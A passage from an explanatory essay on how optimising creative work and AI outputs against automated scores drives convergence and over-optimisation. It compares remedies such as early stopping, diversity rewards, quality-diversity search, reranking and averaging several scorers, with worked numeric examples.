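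A raw model can therefore produce uniform answers without any preference training of its own. But these models were trained on fairly recent text, which may include chatbots' answers, so the friendly opening could have led them to imitate assistants that had been through preference training. GPT-3, the raw model in Padmakumar and He's experiment, came out before ChatGPT, and its training text would have included few such answers. Training a raw model only on text from before chatbots became common, then giving it the same opening, would help to show whether imitation explains the uniformity.

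In another experiment, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a raw Llama model on about 1,000 examples. Adding one example of a comparison that the model already favoured raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one example of an odd comparison, such as comparing time to a sandwich, had no such effect. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. But the model did learn the sandwich comparison when the data contained five to seven copies of the example. Training against a scorer can reward the same feature thousands of times, so the experiment doesn't rule out a scorer introducing a new habit. The experiment also covered only metaphors on five topics.

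### How to tell whether a score caused convergence

To attribute convergence to a score, a study needs four things:

- A group with no score, whose members have the same tools and see the same work by others. Without it, the effects of imitation and shared software look like effects of the score.
- A group with a random target. Any instruction to revise can change work, and people who pursue the same arbitrary target may converge on it, as students did when researchers planted a document at the top of a ranking.
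- A measure of similarity before the score is introduced or changed, because some collections are already very uniform.
- Controls for topic and length. Answers on one topic have a high similarity even when their ideas differ. Length can affect similarity too, and many scorers reward it.

Suppose three groups all start with a mean similarity of 0.60, which rises to 0.70 in the group with the real score, 0.66 in the group with a shared random target and 0.64 in the group with no score. Then 0.04 of the first group's rise would have happened without any score, 0.02 comes from having a common target of any kind, and 0.04 comes from what this particular score rewards. A researcher who studied only the first group would attribute the whole 0.10 to the score.

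Everyone in the random-target group should have the same target. If each creator had a different one, their work might spread out, and the comparison would exaggerate how much the content of the real score mattered.

The studies described so far meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Kind of study | Group with no score | Random target | Similarity beforehand | Topic and length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
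| Logo contests | Partly: some designers had no rating yet | No | Yes, from earlier designs | Same brief |
| Ranking competitions | No | Nearly: a planted winner | Yes | Same query and a word limit |
| *CHASE*, with repeated AI rewriting | No | Yes, in three areas | Yes | Same queries, but length could change |
| Changes to a platform's ranking | No | No | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Field test of Facebook's advertising models | Yes: a model not trained on clicks | No | No | No |
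| Comparisons of training stages | Only the earlier stages | No | Yes | Same prompts |
| Experiments with shared AI tools | Yes: nobody sees a score | No | Sometimes | Usually |

The experiments with shared tools show that work can converge without a score, but they had no group that optimised a score, so we can't tell from them how much a score would add to that convergence. The Facebook test didn't measure similarity between advertisers, and *CHASE* used its random targets to study quality, not convergence.

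Control groups would be easiest to add to ranking competitions. In one group, authors could read one another's documents after every round but never see a ranking. In another, they could see a ranking that puts a randomly chosen document first. If the unranked group's documents grew alike as quickly as those in the ordinary competition, imitation would be enough to explain the convergence.

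## Which changes reduce the distortion, and what do they cost?

Few publishers could test every draft on readers, so most will keep using scores. To reduce the distortion, they can optimise less hard against the score, reward variety, or change the ranking or the scorer. Each of these changes has a drawback, and some improve one outcome while making another worse.

### Stop early and test a shortlist

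The simplest remedy is to stop optimising while the gains are still real. A team can rate the work after every round with a scorer that isn't used in the optimisation, then keep the version that scored highest. Lee and colleagues stopped after one round of refining advertisements for this reason. Stopping early should also protect variety, because a generative model's output tends to become less varied as training moves the model away from its original state.

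Checking against a held-out scorer leaves less data to train the guiding one, because the two can't share test results. The check fails when both scorers make the same error, as they would with the emotive headlines. It also becomes less reliable with use, because a team that changes its prompts whenever the held-out score is low is soon optimising against both scorers. *DEI* (2026) evolves small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer's memory, and it uses separate scores to guide the search and to measure final quality. The guiding score changes during the search, while the final score measures how a program does against a fixed group of human-written opponents.

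Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that another stopping rule prevents any fall in quality. It needs no second scorer, only a limit on how far the score and the goal can differ. Think of the score as an arrow pointing in the direction in which it rises fastest, and of the goal as another arrow at most 30 degrees away. Training first follows the score's arrow, then meets constraints and has to veer off. Once it has veered by more than 60 degrees, a goal 30 degrees off on the other side would be more than 90 degrees from the direction of travel, so further steps could lower quality. At 60 degrees, each step raises the score half as fast as a step straight along its arrow, and the team should stop there. For a limit of θ degrees, the general rule is to stop when

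rate of improvement < sin θ × fastest possible rate

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent learns to cross. Performance on the true goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule, and never fell with it. But stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment. In about four cases out of five there was no fall to prevent, so the rule had no benefit. The guarantee also disappears if the team sets the limit too low. The researchers suggest estimating the angle from available expert judgements, which brings back some of the expense that a score is meant to avoid.

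A team can also let people make the final choice from a shortlist. In the test of 50 emails, a shortlist was much safer than the single top-scoring version. But testing a shortlist takes a large audience. To have an 80% chance of telling a click rate of 3.3% from one of 3.0%, a team needs about 53,000 viewers for each version, or more than half a million for a shortlist of ten. A small publisher may not have that many viewers, and a team that chooses by clicks can still pick a headline that readers dislike.

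In *CutAgent*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a click predictor to train a model that plans advertising videos at the retailer JD.com, but they judged the finished videos by live clicks in a one-week test with over 10 million impressions. Training with the predictor raised the click rate from 1.76% to 2.05%, so at least some of the gain was real. The reward also included points for correct format and variety, which may have contributed.

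### Reward variety directly

A scorer that rates one work at a time gives near-copies the same score, so developers who want variety have to reward it separately. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained a language model on groups of ten stories written for the same prompt. Another language model labelled each story's genre, tone and style, and the reward was highest when the stories were spread evenly across the categories. With three possible tones, for instance, a story earned full marks for tone if the ten split four, three and three, half marks if seven of the ten shared its tone, and nothing if all ten did. Stories also earned more if their characters' names didn't appear in the others.

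Rewarding variety alone could encourage stories that are varied but bad, so the reward includes a quality floor. A story earns points for variety only if it passes at least two of three yes-or-no checks: whether it follows the prompt, is complete and is free of comments from the model about its own writing.

They compared the result with other ways of training the same eight-billion-parameter model. The feature score in the table averages the rewards for genre, tone, style and names:

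| Model | Complete stories | Feature score (0 to 1) | Embedding distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original assistant | 72.6% | 0.378 | 0.125 |
| An earlier diversity method (DDPO) | 1.7% | 0.638 | 0.236 |
| Rewarded for embedding distance | 85.0% | 0.486 | 0.230 |
| Rewarded for story features | 98.5% | 0.705 | 0.226 |

DDPO produced the most varied stories by embedding distance, but almost none of them were complete. Three people rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts, and they gave DDPO 1.8 out of 5 for quality and 2.95 for diversity. The model rewarded for story features got 4.0 and 3.9. The poor quality of DDPO's stories may have lowered their diversity ratings, but an editor wouldn't want variety among such poor stories anyway.

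The third row shows that training can raise a diversity measure without making stories more varied overall. Training on embedding distance raised that distance almost to the highest level in the table, but the stories' tones and styles became less varied than they were just before that training. The feature score could have the same problem, since ten stories with the same plot could still differ in tone, genre and names. The best model was also trained on this score, so the human ratings are stronger evidence for that model than its feature score of 0.705.

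The gain depended partly on earlier training. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos first trained the model on 18 million tokens of fiction, and without that step the same reward raised the feature score only to 0.447. An even spread can also suit a prompt badly. For example, a prompt about a funeral doesn't need a third of its stories to be funny. The method also creates variety only among answers to one prompt. If everyone who used the model got a similar set of ten stories, the favourites they chose might still be much alike.

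### Variety in advertising rewards

*Beyond Quality* describes a system that writes many headlines for one advertisement at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Its reward is the average of five parts: diversity, faithfulness to the advertisement, predicted clicks, the number of headlines and correct formatting. Half of the diversity part penalises shared wording, and the other half counts how many of 16 styles the headlines cover. The developers then removed one part at a time:

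| Rewards used | Word overlap (lower is more varied) | Styles covered | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 2.08 | 63.4% | 76.7 |
| Without diversity | 4.88 | 49.4% | 77.0 |
| Without faithfulness | 0.30 | 39.4% | 75.1 |
| Without predicted clicks | 3.10 | 46.7% | 76.2 |

The diversity reward appears to add 14 percentage points of style coverage with a negligible loss of faithfulness. But removing the click reward, which has no obvious connection to style, lowered coverage by almost 17 points. Either the rewards interact in a way the paper doesn't explain, or results vary a lot from one training run to the next.

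Removing the faithfulness reward almost eliminated shared wording, but the resulting headlines covered the fewest styles. A developer who tracked only word overlap would still have chosen this version. An automated measure of relevance also fell by about a quarter, possibly because an easy way to avoid repeating words is to stop describing the product.

In a live test, the complete system wrote 30 headlines for each advertisement and showed each user the one closest to their interests. Clicks rose by 1.4%, compared with 0.7% for a simpler system. The two systems differed in several ways, so the test doesn't isolate the value of variety, but it suggests that a headline that appeals to few people is useful if the platform can find those people.

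Variety can be expensive when it competes with a predicted response. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, trained a model to write search advertisements for Baidu, a Chinese search engine, and added rewards one after another. Predicted conversion is the estimated share of people shown the text who will click and then do what the advertiser wants, such as buy something:

| Rewards | Predicted conversion | Diversity | Accuracy, relevance and compliance |
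| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Plus predicted conversion | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Plus diversity | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Plus accuracy, relevance and compliance | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |

Optimising for conversion more than halved diversity. The diversity reward reversed that, but predicted conversion fell by 29%. We don't know whether real conversions would have fallen as much. The text with the highest predicted conversion was also less accurate and relevant, so the predictor may have overrated it. In a live test, a refined version of the system in the last row raised real conversions by 9.19% compared with an older system, but the other versions were not tested live.

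Wang and colleagues trained their model with a penalty for phrases that appear too often, then used the same formula to measure diversity. A model can avoid the penalty by swapping synonyms, and they plan to try rewarding variety of meaning. At JD.com, Huang and colleagues based 15% of the reward for video plans on variety, but they don't report results without that part of the reward, so its effect is unknown.

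### Search for many good works

A team can also change what the search keeps, instead of adding variety to the score. The most extreme version is novelty search, developed by the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. It drops the quality score and keeps whatever differs most from the works already found. It therefore can't over-optimise that score, but much of what it keeps may be bad.

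Quality-diversity algorithms keep the best work of each kind. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses one to build varied practice problems for training a language model, describes the standard version, called MAP-Elites:

1. Choose the features that should vary, divide them into a grid of cells and add a few starting works.
2. Pick a work from the grid and change it.
3. Score the new work and find the cell it belongs in.
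4. Keep it if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the work already there, then go back to step 2.

Suppose headlines can be serious or funny, and statements or questions, which gives a grid of four cells. A search might begin like this:

| Round | Headline changed | New headline | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | Serious statement | 5 | Fills an empty cell |
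| 1 | Serious statement | Funny statement | 3 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Serious statement | Serious statement | 6 | Replaces the one that scored 5 |
| 3 | Funny statement | Funny question | 4 | Fills an empty cell |
| 4 | Funny statement | Serious statement | 5 | Discarded, because 6 is higher |
| 5 | Funny question | Serious question | 7 | Fills the last cell |

An editor now has four different headlines to choose from. The best one came from a funny question that scored only 4, and a search for the single highest score would have discarded that question.

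This method also reduces the optimisation pressure behind each winner. If 2,000 candidates fall evenly into 100 cells, each winner is roughly the best of 20 instead of the best of 2,000. In the earlier headline example, formula C won most large batches because the scorer overrated it. With one cell for each of the three formulas, C would win only its own cell, and an editor could still choose A. This benefit depends on whether the grid happens to separate the overrated kind of work from the rest.

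Until recently, the method was hard to use for writing because nobody could easily program a measure of genre or mood. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) used language models to measure these qualities, as well as to write and judge the texts. In one experiment, the system wrote stories about a spy and a politician and placed them on a grid that ran from romance to horror and from happy to tragic endings. A language model chose between two labels for each story, such as romance and horror, and its confidence in the choice determined the story's position on the grid. The system started with three hand-written examples and ran for 2,000 rounds.

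The method filled more of the grid with high-scoring stories than a search that kept only the 100 best, and people's ratings agreed reasonably well with the AI's. But each round required several calls to a language model, and the same kind of AI judge assigned both the scores and the grid positions. If that judge gave high scores to literary-sounding nonsense, the search would keep it in every genre.

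Some cells also stay empty. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) reports that, in a test on writing computer code, its method covered 41% of the grid and the AI-feedback method covered 28%. Some combinations may be impossible, so full coverage may not be a sensible target.

A collection can grow without becoming more varied. *QD-Rec* (2026), which applies quality-diversity search to recommendations, used a language model to decide whether each new entry was different enough from its nearest neighbours. The collection kept growing, but its average diversity hardly changed after about 100 evaluations, so the number of entries was a poor measure of progress. New entries probably filled gaps between old ones without extending the range.

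### Change the ranking

A platform can also leave the scores alone and reorder the results. A common method, maximal marginal relevance, fills each place in a list with the item that has the highest value of

λ × score − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already placed

Suppose the top item has been chosen and λ is 0.75. A near-copy of it with a score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9 gets 0.45, while a different item with a score of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.50 and takes second place. If λ were 1, similarity wouldn't count and the near-copy would take second place instead.

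*Comment Ranking Diversification in Forum Discussions* (2020) had people compare a diversified ranking of comments with the ordinary one, without knowing which was which. With λ at 0.75, they chose the diversified ranking in 68% of trials in one experiment and 63% in another. With λ at 0.25, which diversifies more heavily, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance. Heavy diversification brings in comments that are different but less relevant, which appears to cancel the benefit.

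Reordering changes what people see without changing what creators make. *Performative Recommendation* (Eilat and Rosenfeld, 2023) proposes training the recommender to predict how creators will respond to its scores, and to choose scores that lead them to make more varied work. In the paper's model, each creator moves towards the average taste of their potential audience, as the recommender represents it. The recommender can give two creators different targets by adjusting how it represents each user, unless their potential audiences are identical. In theory, a difference of one user between the audiences can be enough to separate their work, if the recommender doesn't also have to be accurate.

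The test used data on 236 users and 1,520 restaurants from the review site Yelp, with the restaurants' responses simulated over ten rounds of retraining. When the recommender was optimised only for accuracy, diversity fell by about 40%, and reordering the results barely helped. When it also accounted for the restaurants' responses, diversity held steady with almost no loss of accuracy, and doubled when the accuracy target was set at 0.9, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A recommender that rewarded only current diversity kept about 80% of it for the same loss of accuracy.

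The method has to stay in use permanently. When Eilat and Rosenfeld switched off the diversity term after five rounds, diversity dropped immediately. The method also depends on creators behaving as the model assumes. The simulated restaurants responded to every change in their scores, but a real restaurant can't adjust its cuisine each time a platform retrains its recommender.

### Diversified search and stability

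Search engines can also favour variety, but the effect on publishers depends on the formula they use. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) analysed two common methods for diversifying results in a model where publishers compete for one query.

One ranking method is meant to promote variety by rewarding documents for covering aspects of the query that higher-ranked documents cover poorly. Suppose that half of the people who search for "iphone" want prices and half want colours. In the model, a page that gives equal space to both has a relevance of 0.75 to each group, while a page about prices alone has a relevance of 1 to one group and 0 to the other, which averages 0.5. Once a balanced page ranks first, both aspects are equally well covered, so the best page for second place is another balanced one. Every publisher therefore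 writes the same document. Reinman and colleagues proved that this happens with any number of publishers when interest in the aspects is symmetric.

The other method rewards a document for differing from those ranked above it. Publishers then gain nothing by copying, so they never settle on identical pages. With two publishers, the pages settle into a stable state where they differ and neither publisher can gain by rewriting. With three, there may be no stable outcome, and publishers could keep changing their pages indefinitely. Readers would get variety, but a page they relied on last week might now cover a different topic.

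Reinman and colleagues also designed a ranking that places each document by its expected benefit to users, given the documents above it. This ranking always has at least one stable outcome. If users benefit from novelty, the documents in that outcome differ, but if they benefit only from coverage and interest is symmetric, publishers again write identical pages. The proofs assume that publishers know the ranking function, which students in the ranking competitions didn't, so the results may apply less well to them.

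### Use several scorers

Averaging several scorers cancels some of their errors. In the earlier model with normal errors, one scorer had a correlation of 0.7 with quality, and choosing the highest-scoring of 50 drafts gave an expected quality of 1.57. Averaging three such scorers with independent errors raises the correlation to 0.86 and the expected quality to 1.94. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the average has a correlation of 0.77 with quality, and the expected quality is 1.73. If all three make the same errors, averaging them gives no improvement over using one.

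Real scorers miss some of the same flaws. Every image scorer that Hong and colleagues trained against led to broken objects. Scorers that measure different things are less likely to miss the same flaws, but they also conflict, as the rewards did at Baidu.

A stricter option is to use each work's lowest score from any scorer. This guards against tricks that inflate only one scorer's rating, but it also penalises any work that a single scorer rates poorly. An unusual work is more likely than a conventional one to get a low score from at least one scorer, so the rule could raise average quality and reduce variety.

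### Allow for how creators adapt

Strategic classification is the study of scorers that people can respond to. In the standard setting, someone sees how the scorer works and changes their features, at a cost, to maximise

score after the change − cost of the change

The designer chooses the scorer with that response in mind. Suppose a site promotes articles of at least 800 words because good articles have usually been that long. Promotion is worth $100 to a writer, and padding costs $20 per 100 words. Writers will now pad any article that would naturally run to between 300 and 800 words, and length stops indicating quality. If the site raises the threshold to 1,300 words, only articles that would naturally have at least 800 are worth padding, so the site promotes the same articles it would have promoted at 800 words if nobody padded. The score is accurate again, but the good articles are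 worse because they now contain up to 500 words of padding.

The site could instead keep retraining its scorer on the work that people now produce, which can correct some errors. For example, a scorer that overrates headlines with four emotive words will improve once writers publish such headlines and readers ignore them. But readers have to see the bad headlines first, and creators may adapt again before the next update.

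Retraining can also settle on a poor outcome. Performative prediction, which extends strategic classification over time, is the study of predictions that change the data they are later tested on. Suppose that statements always draw clicks from 2.2% of viewers. Questions draw more, but less so as they become common:

click rate for questions = 3.0% − 0.7% × share of headlines that are questions

When half of the headlines are questions, questions get a click rate of 2.65% and other headlines get 2.2%. The scorer therefore rates questions higher, and writers switch to them until almost every headline is a question. The rate for questions then falls to 2.3%, but this is still above 2.2%, so the retrained scorer still scores them higher. Its predictions are correct, and no writer has a reason to switch back. But the average click rate is now 2.3%, compared with about 2.43% for the even mixture,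 and the headlines have almost no variety. More data wouldn't help, because the scorer compares headlines within the current mixture, and the problem is the mixture itself.

In the restaurant simulation, the recommender optimised only for accuracy ranked restaurants almost perfectly while diversity collapsed. Eilat and Rosenfeld suggest that the restaurants had become so alike that almost any top ten was correct. A platform that monitored only accuracy could have mistaken the loss of variety for an improvement in its scorer.

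### Keep the criteria hidden

Platforms often keep their criteria secret so that creators can't learn which tricks work. There is little direct evidence that this helps. The students in the ranking competitions converged by copying whoever ranked first, even though they never knew the ranking function. Caption writers and job applicants who saw no scores acted on guesses about their judges.

Hiding the scoring formula works least well against software, because a team that can request as many scores as it likes can optimise against them without knowing how the scorer works. Limiting the number of requests would probably do more. Secrecy also harms creators who aren't trying to cheat, because they can't find out why a good work scored badly. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, making tricks harder to discover can even lower quality, because creators spend effort looking for them. Some information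 is also useful to share, since designers in the logo contests took more creative risks when they could see that rivals had top ratings.

### Which remedy addresses which outcome

| Remedy | Score rising faster than quality | Quality falling | Diversity falling | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop early | Limits it | Limits it | Slows it | Real gains given up |
| Test a shortlist on people | Reveals it | Prevents it if the test measures the goal | No effect | A large audience |
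| Reward variety in training | No direct effect | Can cause it without a quality floor | Reduces it within the group measured | Lower predicted response |
| Quality-diversity search | Limits it by spreading the search | Limits it if the grid isolates overrated work | Prevents it on the chosen features | Many more evaluations |
| Reorder results for variety | No effect | Can lower relevance if heavy | Reduces it in what people see | Some relevance |
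| Anticipate creators' responses | Not tested | Not tested | Reduced it in simulations | Some accuracy, permanently |
| Average several scorers | Reduces it if their errors differ | Reduces it if their blind spots differ | No direct effect | More data and computing |
| Retrain on adapted work | Reduces it | Helps after a delay | Can leave it in place | Readers see the failures first |
| Hide the criteria | Uncertain | Uncertain | Didn't prevent it in ranking competitions | Less guidance for honest creators |
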